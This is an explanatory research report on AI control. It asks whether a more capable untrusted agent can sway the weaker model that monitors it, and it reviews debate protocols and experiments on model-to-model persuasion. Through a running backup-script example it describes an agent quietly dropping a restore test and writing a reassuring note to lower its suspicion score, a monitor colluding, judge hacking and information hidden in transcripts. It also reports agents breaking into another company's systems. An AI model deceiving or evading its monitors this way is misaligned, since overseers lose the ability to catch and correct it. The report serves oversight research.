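# Can a stronger AI model sway the weaker model that monitors it?

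## How a weaker model comes to watch a stronger one

AI developers increasingly use their models as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, writing and running code with only occasional human checks. To check that work, developers use monitors, which are models that read another model's actions or outputs and flag or score what looks wrong. Safety researchers closely study an arrangement in which the work is done by a capable model that might act against its developer's wishes, called the untrusted model. Its monitor is a trusted model, one that the developer judges unlikely to do so, and is usually the weaker of the two. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe this as a common way to frame the problem of overseeing capable systems: a weaker judge, human or machine, tries to get useful work out of a powerful model that it has no grounds to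 trust.

"Trusted" here means loyal, and a loyal model can still be wrong. The abilities that make the untrusted model worth using, such as wider knowledge or better reasoning, could also help it persuade its monitor to abandon a correct verdict. The monitor might also recognise misbehaviour and let it pass. Most of the evidence on either danger comes from related experiments, such as tests in which one model argues with another over quiz questions, and much less comes from monitors at work.

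### Why the weaker model gets the job

Suppose an AI company copies its billing records to a second machine every night. The job has grown slow, so an engineer asks a coding agent, running on the company's newest model, to speed it up. The agent's new script takes four minutes instead of forty, mostly because it skips the step that tested whether the records could be restored from the copy. Nothing visibly breaks, so if a copy were unusable, the company would find out only when it needed the backup.

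Faults of this kind are easy to miss. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) covers only one operator and one platform, so it proves little by itself. In that case, trial runs worked well for behaviour the operator could see, but the clearest failures were in places like backups and automated recovery.

Why not have a person read every script? There are far too many. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes it as given that people cannot approve each action once agents work through long chains of them. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collect figures that Anthropic has published about its own agents. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, which is one or two in every thousand, and people read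 about 50. So a flagged record has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a human reader. (The figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.)

Even after a serious incident, investigators still use AI models to help read the transcripts. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the evaluation organisation METR had about 1,300 transcripts to go through, many of them millions of words or parts of words long. Its investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help analyse the material, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026).

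So a machine does most of the reading, and the company has to decide which one. Its newest model would be the best reader but has the shortest track record. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. Testing doesn't settle the matter either. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. An older model is easier to trust because it has had more users and more time for its faults to surface, and it may also be too limited to plan and conceal elaborate sabotage.

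Running the most capable monitors over all traffic is also expensive, so developers often apply cheap monitors broadly and keep stronger ones for riskier activity, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes.

Leaving an old monitor in place creates a risk. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to analyze the hazards of a generic AI company. One hazard arises as soon as the company upgrades the model inside its agent while the checks around the agent remain tuned to the old model.

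Not all monitors are weaker than the models they watch, though. AISI calls it typical for one frontier agent to monitor another, and monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. A strong monitor narrows the difference in ability but brings back the problem of trust, because developers who think a model is too new to trust with the backup script can't trust it to check the script either. Developers currently can't buy a monitor that is both strong and well proven.

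### One change, followed through

The agent finishes its script and proposes the change, with a short note on what it did and why. The monitor receives a record of the session, which contains the agent's actions, the reasoning text it wrote while planning them, or both, depending on the set-up (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). The monitor then returns a suspicion score. For example, in an exercise listed in Apollo Research's *From Research to Product*, 16 language models graded the records of coding agents on a severity scale from 1 to 10.

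Suppose the backup script gets a 7. Whether a person reviews it depends on the other scores that week. If reviewers have time for 50 cases, they get the 50 most suspicious and the rest proceed, so the cut-off could fall at 6 or at 9. An untrusted model trying to get its script accepted would only need a score just below the cut-off, and would not have to convince the monitor that the script was harmless. The cut-off has to be high because there are so few human reviewers.

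Real systems have more layers. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI's system can start with lightweight classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent examines whatever the reviewer flags. If the evidence points to a problem that might need intervention, the system alerts human responders, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Apart from the classifiers, every automated layer is a model reading text, much of which the untrusted model wrote.

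The check also tends to come late. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that frontier companies monitor their internal agents "offline", meaning that the monitor reads the transcript after the agent has acted. Carlucci and colleagues add that the score may arrive after the change has already gone into the shared code. The backup could run for a night or two without its test before anybody saw the score of 7. Some monitors block an action before it happens, which limits the damage from faults they catch but doesn't help with faults they miss.

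### Four ways the check can fail

Now suppose the script gets a 2 and goes through. Several quite different things could have happened, and they call for different repairs.

The monitor read the new script and followed most of it, but did not work out that the restore test no longer runs. It may have lacked the skill, in which case a better monitor would have caught the problem.

A monitor can also miss bad behavior because someone or something kept the evidence from it. If a setting that turns off a test is in a file the monitor never receives, even a more skilled monitor would miss it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites a pilot by METR that found such gaps in Anthropic's internal monitoring, which left out traffic from outside Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and missed all calls to subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts).

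Persuasion, by contrast, means changing a monitor's verdict by what is said to it, whether or not the claim is true. Suppose the monitor notices the missing test and is about to give a high score. Then it reads the agent's claim in a note that the storage system already verifies every copy, and it gives a 2 instead. If the storage system does verify every copy, the agent has corrected the monitor's mistake, as an explanation should. Counting changed verdicts therefore measures harm only if somebody also knows which verdicts were right.

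Carlucci and colleagues describe a similar effect in human reviewers. They argue that because the agent's rationale arrives with its code, a reviewer tends to confirm the stated intent instead of judging the code independently. They expect this even when the reviewer is careful and has plenty of time. They inferred the effect from the structure of the review process and did not observe it, so its size is unknown.

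In collusion, the monitor recognises the missing restore test as misbehaviour but passes it as acceptable, without the agent having to argue for it. Pistillo and colleagues list collusion as a risk alongside shared blind spots, and the two are easy to confuse. If the agent and monitor come from the same family of models, both might regard restore tests as a waste of time. The monitor would then have recognised no misbehaviour, and the failure would be a lack of skill in both models. In either case a bad script gets a low score, so only evidence about what the monitor recognised can tell the two apart.

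monika_j and Hobbhahn draw similar lines when they set out what a developer should have to demonstrate about its monitors. They treat it as one claim that monitors cover all internal uses, as another that monitors would detect a rogue deployment, and as yet another that the monitors themselves deserve trust. Persuasion cuts across these. A monitor could see everything, understand the script perfectly well and have no disloyal tendencies, and still end up with the wrong score because of a well-written note.

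From here on, this report covers persuasion and collusion. Lack of skill and hidden evidence are also serious problems, but engineers know roughly how to address them, by improving the monitor and showing it more. Neither remedy is as straightforward for persuasion and collusion, because showing the monitor more of the agent's own words gives the agent more opportunity to persuade it, and a more capable monitor may be harder to trust.

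### Why researchers use judges instead

To measure persuasion among real monitors, a researcher would need to know whether the monitor's first verdict was correct in each case, and usually nobody knows. The fault in the backup script, for example, might not come to light for a year, if ever. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) summarises a report in which the US standards agency NIST notes that reliable data on the right answer are often unavailable at scale in live operation.

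A question-answering test removes the difficulty. The researcher picks a question with a known answer and records the weaker model's answer before and after a stronger model argues its case. If the answer changes from right to wrong, that counts as one swayed verdict. Repeating the test over a thousand questions gives the rate of swayed verdicts. The weaker model stands in for the monitor and is called a judge, meaning a model or person that gives a verdict after reading arguments. Studies repeatedly use two formats. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer unopposed. In debate, two models argue and at least one is free to attack the other's answer.

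The stand-in leaves out much of the monitoring task, including its length. A quiz question fits in a paragraph, and the judge is shown the point in dispute. A monitor has to find the missing test in a long session before anyone can argue about it.

Deferring to the stronger model is also wrong far more often in laboratory tests than in real monitoring. In the usual consultancy test, as Recchia and colleagues explain, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always defers is right only half the time. A monitor at work that always defers is nearly always right, because nearly every script is fine. Laboratory judges therefore have a reason for suspicion that monitors lack, and a low rate of swayed verdicts in the laboratory may understate how often monitors are swayed. Recchia and colleagues came closer to real conditions in one of their own studies, which used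 human judges and questions on which the model was right 75% of the time. The model's 25% error rate was still far higher than the rate at which Anthropic's monitors flag records, which is one or two in a thousand.

They also re-examined earlier, more hopeful results on human judges and concluded that the judges had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

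What worries me less is the artificiality of the questions than the absence of motive.

The biggest omission in quiz experiments is motive. The experimenter assigns the model a side, and the model has nothing to gain from winning. An untrusted model with its own aims could choose which script to tamper with and when, and could behave perfectly for months beforehand. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) pit models against each other in games that imitate oversight. They acknowledge that their experiments share this limitation, because playing at escape is very different from escaping.

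Some tests are more realistic than a quiz but less realistic than monitoring actual work. GovAI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they have constructed to contain harmful actions. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* describes collecting real records of coding agents and planting failures in them, drawn from a library of more than 40 types, so that the right verdict is at least approximately known. Unlike a quiz, these tests give the monitor a long record to read. But the argument in a finished transcript can't be adapted to the monitor reading it, so the tests measure a monitor's skill better than its resistance to persuasion.

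### How large is the gap?

The capability gap is the difference in general ability between the overseen model and its overseer. Researchers measure it in several ways, all rough.

The simplest measure of a model's strength is its size, which is the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, inside it. Size tracks ability fairly well within a family of models that share a training recipe, but it is misleading across families because a newer small model can beat an older large one. Many companies also don't disclose the sizes of their models.

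Benchmark scores, the share of correct answers on a fixed test, measure ability more directly. But two models that score 98% and 99% may differ widely on harder work. Test questions also leak into training data, and a high score in mathematics is weak evidence that a model would notice a missing restore test.

Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, are calculated from wins and losses in head-to-head contests, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning. Engels and colleagues take their ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. These ratings have no maximum, and they can be used to compare any two models on the site. However, Engels and colleagues found that some of the weaker models strayed from the expected pattern in a simple counting game, and they suggest that the ratings may partly reflect people's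 preferences rather than the models' intelligence.

A model can presumably gain Arena votes by sounding confident and agreeable, and those same qualities might sway a judge. If research on persuasion finds that models with high Arena ratings are more persuasive, part of that correlation may come from using the ratings to measure a model's strength.

Engels and colleagues also rate each model separately for attacking and for guarding in each game, because a model's general ability may not match its skill at a particular oversight task. In the backup example, the relevant gap is between the agent's ability to write and defend a bad script and the monitor's ability to recognize it as bad. None of the general measures captures this gap directly.

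## Three views of the contest between a strong model and a weak monitor

Researchers disagree about what would decide a contest between a strong model and a weak monitor. One view is that the stronger model has the advantage simply because it is stronger. Supporters of debate reply that good rules can still lead a weak judge to the right verdict. Recent work on how models influence one another suggests that neither view holds in general, because the result depends on which two models are paired. The backup script, with its missing restore test and reassuring note, is a useful test of all three views.

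### The case for the stronger model

The agent has an advantage from the start because it writes the note that tells the monitor about the change, and it decides what to leave out. A more capable agent can also predict better how the monitor will react. Suppose one explanation in a hundred would fool this monitor. An honest agent would give one of those only by accident, so the monitor would look very reliable in tests on honest agents. An agent that wanted to fool the monitor would look for those explanations, and it would get better at finding them as it came to understand the monitor better. A low average error rate is therefore weak evidence that the monitor can withstand an agent trying to fool it.

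Judges also have biases that a capable model can exploit. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, acknowledge this problem with debate, the method they propose. People tend to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion, so an opponent may struggle to talk a judge out of a falsehood the judge already believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, warn that advanced systems may learn to exploit such biases. Winning a judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of being right is called judge hacking. If the monitor's training data describe thousands of storage systems that verify their own copies, the monitor may need little convincing that this system does too.

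The monitor may also be unable to follow the agent's reasoning. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe the same difficulty with human experts. An expert can be justifiably confident of many things she couldn't prove to a layperson in small steps, because her confidence rests partly on long experience and on concepts the layperson lacks. Similarly, a strong agent may honestly give reasons that its monitor can't check. If the monitor rejects whatever it can't follow, the company loses much of what it wanted the strong model for, but accepting such reasons on trust would let a dishonest agent use them too.

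Training could make this worse. Barnes and Christiano argue that when nobody knows the right answer, any system of rewards is likely to favour the answer that sounds plausible to the supervisor over the one the model believes. A model with a lot of such training would be well practised at sounding plausible.

Carro and colleagues give a similar warning, based on their own experiments. They doubt that debate helps weaker AI judges the way it helps people, and they worry about training and control pipelines that run without a human. They don't go so far as to say that the stronger model always wins.

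Some contests don't depend on which model is stronger. If the monitor can run the restore test itself, or search the script for the line that calls it, a note from the agent won't change what it finds. The stronger model has the greatest advantage when the monitor has to rely on the agent's account. Supporters of debate try to reduce that reliance until the monitor only has to check something small and definite.

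### The case for good rules

In the debate game of Irving and colleagues, two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each model has a reason to expose the other's errors. Neither model has to lie, and both may give the same answer, unlike in most later experiments, where the experimenter assigns the sides.

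The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this claim as something to test, since it could be true for some judges and questions but not others.

Lying may be harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to defend a whole argument while the opponent only has to refute one step. If an argument has 100 steps and one flaw, a judge with time to check one step at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, and would need to check 50 to have an even chance. But if an opponent points to the flawed step, one check is enough. The opponent can't win by pointing to a sound step, because the judge would check it and find nothing wrong. So the judge doesn't need to understand the other 99 steps, although it does have to judge the disputed step correctly.

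The opponent can lead the judge to the faulty step over several rounds. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. In a smaller version of their example, one model, Alice, claims there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can't count them all, so it asks her for separate counts below and above 500. The true counts are 95 and 73. Alice's two counts have to add up to 170, so at least one of them must be wrong. Her opponent, Bob, says which, and Alice has to split that half again, which again leaves at least one false count. After about ten splits a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has only had to do some addition and one easy test.

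Irving and colleagues generalise this with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory that solving them takes. They replace the human judge with a program, H, that has to finish in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, q. The debaters have unlimited computing power. What the judge can settle then depends on who takes part:

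| Who takes part | The answer is yes if | Problems within reach |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | H(q) accepts | P, the problems the judge can solve unaided |
| One model, which supplies evidence x | some x makes H(q, x) accept | NP, where solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find |
| Two models with one turn each | some x makes H(q, x, y) accept whatever the reply y | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
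| Two models with many turns | the first model has a good move for every reply, to the end | PSPACE, the problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take |

Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is vastly larger than P, though nobody has proved it. Perfect play in the board game Go, with a limit on the number of moves, is in PSPACE. A beginner who can't tell whether a champion's move is good can still watch two champions play on from that move and count the score at the end. The judge in a debate is in the beginner's position, and follows one line of argument between strong opponents in place of all the lines they might have taken.

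Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, and they don't expect trained models to reach all of PSPACE. They also meant debate for training, with judges rewarding honest debaters until the model learned to be honest and could simply answer questions. But a monitor watches an agent that nobody has shown to be honest. The logic of debate applies to monitoring only if someone gives the agent an opponent. In the backup case, a second model would read the script and point to the line that skips the restore test, so the monitor would check one line instead of a whole session.

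### When the opponent can't find the flaw

The prime-counting game implicitly requires Bob to always know which half contains the error, so he has to count the primes himself. This is easy below 1,000, but no computer could do it for numbers hundreds of digits long.

Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in 2020 when testing debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. The dishonest debaters found several ways to cheat, and better rules stopped most of them. For instance, to counter deliberate ambiguity, the rules let an opponent ask a saved copy of a debater what an earlier statement meant. The copy wouldn't know which point was now in dispute, so it couldn't pick the convenient meaning. But they found no rule that stopped what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is false but neither can tell which step is wrong.

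In the 100-step example, the honest opponent is sure that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because it solved the problem another way, but it can say only that each step has a 1% chance of being the bad one. The judge is therefore back to checking steps at random. It can't distrust every long argument whose opponent says there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. If the judge thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one hidden flaw, and it checks a random step and finds it correct, its confidence in the argument rises only from 50% to about 50.25%. This is because the step was certain to be correct if the argument was sound and 99% likely to be correct if it was flawed.

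Barnes and Christiano give a cleaner example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a number more than 600 digits long, and mathematicians know that it is the product of two primes but don't know which. One debater honestly shows that it isn't prime, using a standard test that doesn't reveal the factors. The other picks a large number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but an opponent that could reliably identify the false one could also find the factors, which nobody knows how to do.

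They conceded that a judge might see through this trick, since the two arguments look so different. They worried more about the physics arguments, where the honest ones could also be long and depend on every step, so the dishonest ones looked much like them. They concluded that debate can support an argument only if the argument is short enough to search for flaws or robust enough to hold despite a few. They also believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

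One solution is to reduce the computation the honest side needs. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computing, where the original theory had assumed an exponential amount. However, the debaters have to write out the full argument in steps a human could judge. For the backup script, that would mean documenting why every line works, and the main attraction of debate had been that it would make such documentation unnecessary.

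### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short debates and change the opponent's task. The opponent no longer has to find the flaw, only to be realistic about how likely each part is to contain it. One model, the prover, makes a claim and defends it, and the other, the estimator, assigns probabilities. Each round goes as follows:

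1. The prover breaks the current claim into smaller subclaims.
2. The estimator states how likely each subclaim is to be true, and how those likelihoods hang together.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and commits itself on whether the estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the process repeats until the judge can decide the claim directly.

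The prover earns points in proportion to the estimator's error if it predicted its direction correctly, and loses points if it didn't. In the last round, the judge's verdict determines the error. In earlier rounds, the error is the difference between the estimator's previous figure for a claim and the figure implied by its new estimates for the claim's parts. The prover also gets some reward at the start if its answer to the main question matches the estimator's.

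Suppose the dishonest prover in the 100-step example doesn't know where the flaw is either. The estimator gives the whole argument no chance of being right and each step a 99% chance. These figures are consistent because the estimator believes that exactly one step is false. (This is why it has to state how the likelihoods depend on each other. If the doubts were independent, the chance of all 100 steps being right would be 0.99^100, or about 37%.) If the prover picks a step and claims that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 points if the step is true, which happens in 99 cases out of 100, and loses 0.99 points if the step is false. Its average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. Claiming that the figure is too high also gains it nothing on average, so the prover doesn't benefit from hiding the flaw, even from itself.

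An honest prover does better. If the estimator gives a true claim a low probability, the estimator must either keep its figures consistent until the last round, where the judge contradicts them, or switch to truthful figures partway, which exposes a mismatch with its earlier ones. The possible reward grows each round so that catching the estimator late makes up for everything the prover lost earlier.

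Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, honest answers win on average, and that the estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's. However, the computing they allow the estimator grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so a real debate would have to split the 100 steps a few at a time. The result is also about averages and incentives, so it doesn't guarantee the right verdict on any particular question. Finally, the proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure for constructing it requires knowing the true answers, so nobody could run it.

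The most restrictive assumption is stability, which means that an argument's conclusion shouldn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure it with a number, ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. In the worst case, a 25% risk of error in each favourable study could make that outcome certain, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 100 steps that all have to be right, a 1% risk of error in each step could already make failure certain, so ρ is 100.

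The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. For the chain, this is roughly a hundred debates. Splitting the chain into halves over seven rounds still takes 2 to the power of 7, or 128, debates, because each split has a ρ of 2. This is no better than checking steps at random. So the new rules help most where many pieces of evidence independently support a conclusion, and least where one wrong step invalidates it. Arguments about code can be of either kind. A broad set of tests makes the case for a script more stable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a prover should supply one. The claim that nobody will ever need the restore test has much less support.

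If the prover has no stable argument, the rules reject its claim even when the claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this reduces usefulness but not safety, because a false claim still doesn't win. But if a company has time to review only 50 flagged cases a week, a monitor that rejected many sound scripts would soon be a safety problem too, because reviewers might not get to the bad one.

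Stability has also been the hardest part to get right. An earlier version of the paper defined it in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plainer account for other researchers, leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments at all. In a reply there, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it solved the examples she had started from. She explained that her complaint had always been that judges can't recognise good arguments of this type, and that throwing out everything that might be obfuscated doesn't help them do so. I find no answer to that in the proof, which isn't presented as a way to tell a sound but unstable argument from a false one.

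### The opponent has to be strong too

Another assumption, that the two debaters have similar abilities, matters even more for unequal models. Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that if one debater is too strong, it may be able to tell lies the other can't refute. They proposed using the same model on both sides. The newer rules still depend on this assumption. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, a reader asked what happens when the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the two must have similar abilities, and that the result wouldn't hold if the prover were a stronger or very different model.

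For example, suppose the prover knows that step 63 of the 100 is false. The estimator has given it a 99% chance of being true, like all the others. The prover picks step 63 and claims that the figure is too high. When the judge agrees, the prover gains 0.99 points, a large reward, even though it is defending a false conclusion.

Debate can therefore make up for a weak judge, but not for a weak opponent. This is awkward for a company that trusts only its weaker model. That model could be the judge, but the opponent would have to be about as strong as the agent. The obvious candidate is a second copy of the agent's model, which the company trusts no more than the first, so it would be counting on two untrusted models to work against each other.

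Irving and colleagues rely on the scoring to keep the two debaters from colluding. They considered an option that sounds less dangerous than training models to win arguments, which was to reward both debaters whenever both seemed honest. However, nobody can define honesty in advance well enough to reward it, and two debaters with a shared reward could settle on consistent lies. A contest with one winner removes the incentive to do so, at least for models that try to maximize their score.

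### The case for looking at the pair

Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* that no one can predict such contests from each model's individual traits. They studied pairs of models that disagreed about how to classify short texts, and did not study monitors. They concluded that developers have to test models in the combinations in which they will work.

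Laustsen and colleagues argue that the listener's susceptibility matters more than the speaker's persuasiveness. Susceptibility is how far a model's verdicts shift, on average, after it hears a dissenting model, and persuasiveness is how far a model shifts other models' verdicts, on average. They also argue that neither size nor consistency reliably predicts how a model will behave. This is plausible because standing by a verdict under challenge is a different skill from reaching it, and developers may have trained a very able model to give way politely when somebody disagrees.

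Supporters of debate accept part of this. Irving and colleagues argue that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve. They leave open whether people are above the threshold, and suggest picking better judges or combining several if they aren't. A weak monitor might well be below it, in which case no set of rules would help much.

The view contains two claims with different practical consequences. If the outcome depends largely on the listener, a company could test its monitors against a few speakers, keep the one that resists persuasion, and expect it to resist new agents too. If the outcome depends on the specific pair, that expectation is unsafe, and the company would have to test every pair. With four agent models and three possible monitors, it would have twelve pairs to test, and each new agent would add three more.

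A monitor should also change its verdict sometimes, since some of the agent's explanations will be correct. A monitor that never did so would score perfectly on susceptibility but ignore every correct explanation.

### Where the views predict different things

These positions overlap, and somebody could hold parts of all three. They do part on some questions that experiments can address.

The views differ on whether persuasiveness grows with capability. If strength decides the outcome, more capable models should change more verdicts, even when they argue for something false. The false cases are essential because capable models are right more often, so a rise in persuasiveness could simply mean that judges are sensibly following better advice. If the outcome depends on which model is paired with which judge, persuasiveness should not rise steadily with capability, or the rise should disappear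 with a different set of judges.

Supporters of debate expect a judge to do better after hearing two sides than after hearing one. But the judge also has to do better than one that hears no arguments, because a company could keep the agent's explanations from the monitor and let it read only the script. Carro and colleagues found that debate passed a test of this kind more reliably when the judges were people than when they were weaker models.

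An opponent might protect the judge only until training has given the models practice at winning. Irving and colleagues describe one possible failure, in which both models learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One model then returns to lying and wins for a while. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists what debate would still need to work as a training method, including a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and assurance that training explores enough of the possible strategies. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report that training with prover-estimator rules didn't lead to honest play, but they used a very small model, so the result is weak evidence about large ones.

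The effect of a widening capability gap is harder to state because there are two gaps. In theory, debate can work despite a large gap between the debaters and the judge, provided the judge is above the threshold, but it can work with hardly any gap between the debaters. If the theory is right, making both debaters stronger should do little harm, while strengthening only the dishonest one should do a lot. Someone who thinks strength alone decides the outcome would expect both changes to hurt. An experiment that widens only one gap can't show the effect of widening the other.

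All three views assume that the judge is trying to reach the right verdict, so they don't address whether monitors would collude. The rules of debate give the debaters a reason to oppose each other, but *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that unwanted information may still pass through the transcript when the debate is honest and follows the rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also count information hidden in subclaims among the problems they haven't solved. The judge, however, has no reason under the rules to oppose anyone. If the monitor recognises that the restore test is missing and passes the script anyway, it doesn't help for an opponent to point to the exact line, because the monitor already knows about the problem.

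## Whether more capable models are more persuasive to other models

Experiments in which models argue with each other only partly support the idea that a more capable agent would persuade its monitor to change more verdicts. When the speaker has a single message, the outcome depends mostly on which model receives it. The most capable speakers are more persuasive than others when they try to persuade and have several rounds to do it. Nearly all of this evidence comes from quiz questions, opinions and short texts, and most of it comes from models far less capable than today's best.

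### A single exchange

In an October 2026 study, Laustsen and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used a small and a large version of Google's Gemma (4 and 27 billion parameters), Meta's Llama (8 and 70 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen (7 and 72 billion), plus OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 billion). The models classified almost 240,000 short texts, deciding whether a statement was positive or negative, whether the answer to a commonsense question was yes or no, or whether a remark was sarcastic or literal. Sarcasm was the hardest to classify because it is often difficult to recognize without context.

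Each test had two rounds. In the first, both models separately labelled the same text and wrote a short explanation. If they disagreed, one of them became the judge. In the second round, the judge read both labels and explanations and decided again. The researchers ran each round ten times per text because a model's answer can vary between runs.

The influence score is the change in how often the judge gives the speaker's label. Suppose a judge working alone calls a remark literal in all ten runs. After reading an argument for "sarcastic" from another model, the speaker, it gives that label in eight of ten runs. The probability of that label has risen from 0 to 0.8, so the score is 0.8.

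If a judge's answer varies between runs, the test runs in both directions. For example, a judge might answer "sarcastic" in two runs out of ten when working alone. After answering "literal" and reading the case for "sarcastic", it answers "sarcastic" in seven runs out of ten, a shift of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. After answering "sarcastic" and reading the case for "literal", it answers "literal" in nine runs, up from eight, which adds 0.1. The remark scores 0.6 out of a possible (1 − 0.2) + (1 − 0.8) = 1. Shifts away from the speaker's label go into a separate tally, and neither tally depends on who was right.

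Most pairs scored above 0.5, and many above 0.75. Judges usually dropped their own label after reading one short explanation from a model they had no particular reason to believe.

The judges' susceptibility varied roughly twice as much as the speakers' persuasiveness. In the main comparison, which used the largest model from each company, the standard deviation across models and tasks was 0.19 for susceptibility and 0.10 for persuasiveness. On sarcasm, for example, Gemma 27B had a susceptibility of 0.89 and GPT-OSS had 0.28. But the comparison included only four models, so one unusual judge could account for much of the spread.

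### Certainty and stubbornness

Across the twelve combinations of model and task, the more consistent judges tended to be more susceptible to persuasion, with a rank correlation of 0.61. On sarcasm, Gemma 27B was both the most consistent judge and the most susceptible. Laustsen and colleagues report that it labelled 99.95% of the remarks the same way every time. Their table of first-round labels implies about 98%, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

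A likely reason is that consistency on a hard task can come from a bias toward one answer. Gemma 27B consistently gave one of the two labels to about 92% of the remarks, although the two classes were about equally common, and one explanation was enough to overcome this bias. A monitor that gives the backup script a 7 on every run may have identified what is wrong with it, or it may give a 7 to every script that touches backups.

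Asking a model how sure it is doesn't seem to help it resist persuasion either. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) found that stating a confidence level made models give in sooner, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

Some judges hardened their positions when challenged. On average, this happened in 7% of exchanges on sentiment and 15% on sarcasm, but for some pairs it happened in more than 40%. Qwen 72B did this most. When Llama 70B disagreed with it about sarcasm, Qwen scored 0.13 for yielding and −0.58 for hardening. Counting only yielding would miss Qwen's shift away from Llama's view. In the backup case, the equivalent would be a monitor that was about to give the script a 7 but gave it a 9 after reading the agent's reassuring note. The higher score is welcome if the script is bad, but a monitor that reacts this way to honest explanations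 will waste reviewers' time.

Qwen's resistance to persuasion depended on seeing its own earlier answer. When the researchers left that answer out of the second round, Qwen's score for yielding to Llama rose from 0.13 to 0.76. The same change barely affected Llama 70B. Having a monitor write down its verdict before it reads the agent's note might therefore help some monitors a great deal and others not at all.

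### Does size help the speaker?

Laustsen and colleagues paired the small and large models within each family to test the effect of size. The larger models were more persuasive overall, but most of that advantage came from models arguing with copies of themselves. The advantage disappeared for Gemma and Llama when the researchers excluded those pairs. When their detailed scores for sarcasm are averaged, the small Llama moved the large one by 0.47, and the large one moved the small one by 0.41. Qwen was the exception, as its large model moved the small one by 0.49, and the small one moved the large one by 0.16.

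Swapping the speaker in this comparison also swaps the judge, so the small Llama might look persuasive only because the large Llama is easily swayed. The detailed scores allow a rough check that keeps the judge the same. The table shows how far each large model moved on sarcasm, using only remarks that the speaker and the judge had each labelled both sarcastic and not sarcastic across their ten runs.

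| Judge | Moved by its smaller sibling | Moved by a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Llama 70B | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.21 | 0.43 |

This check shows the same pattern. A larger speaker had a big advantage only in the Qwen family. The check is imperfect, since the remarks differ between the columns and a copy might persuade because it is familiar, regardless of its size.

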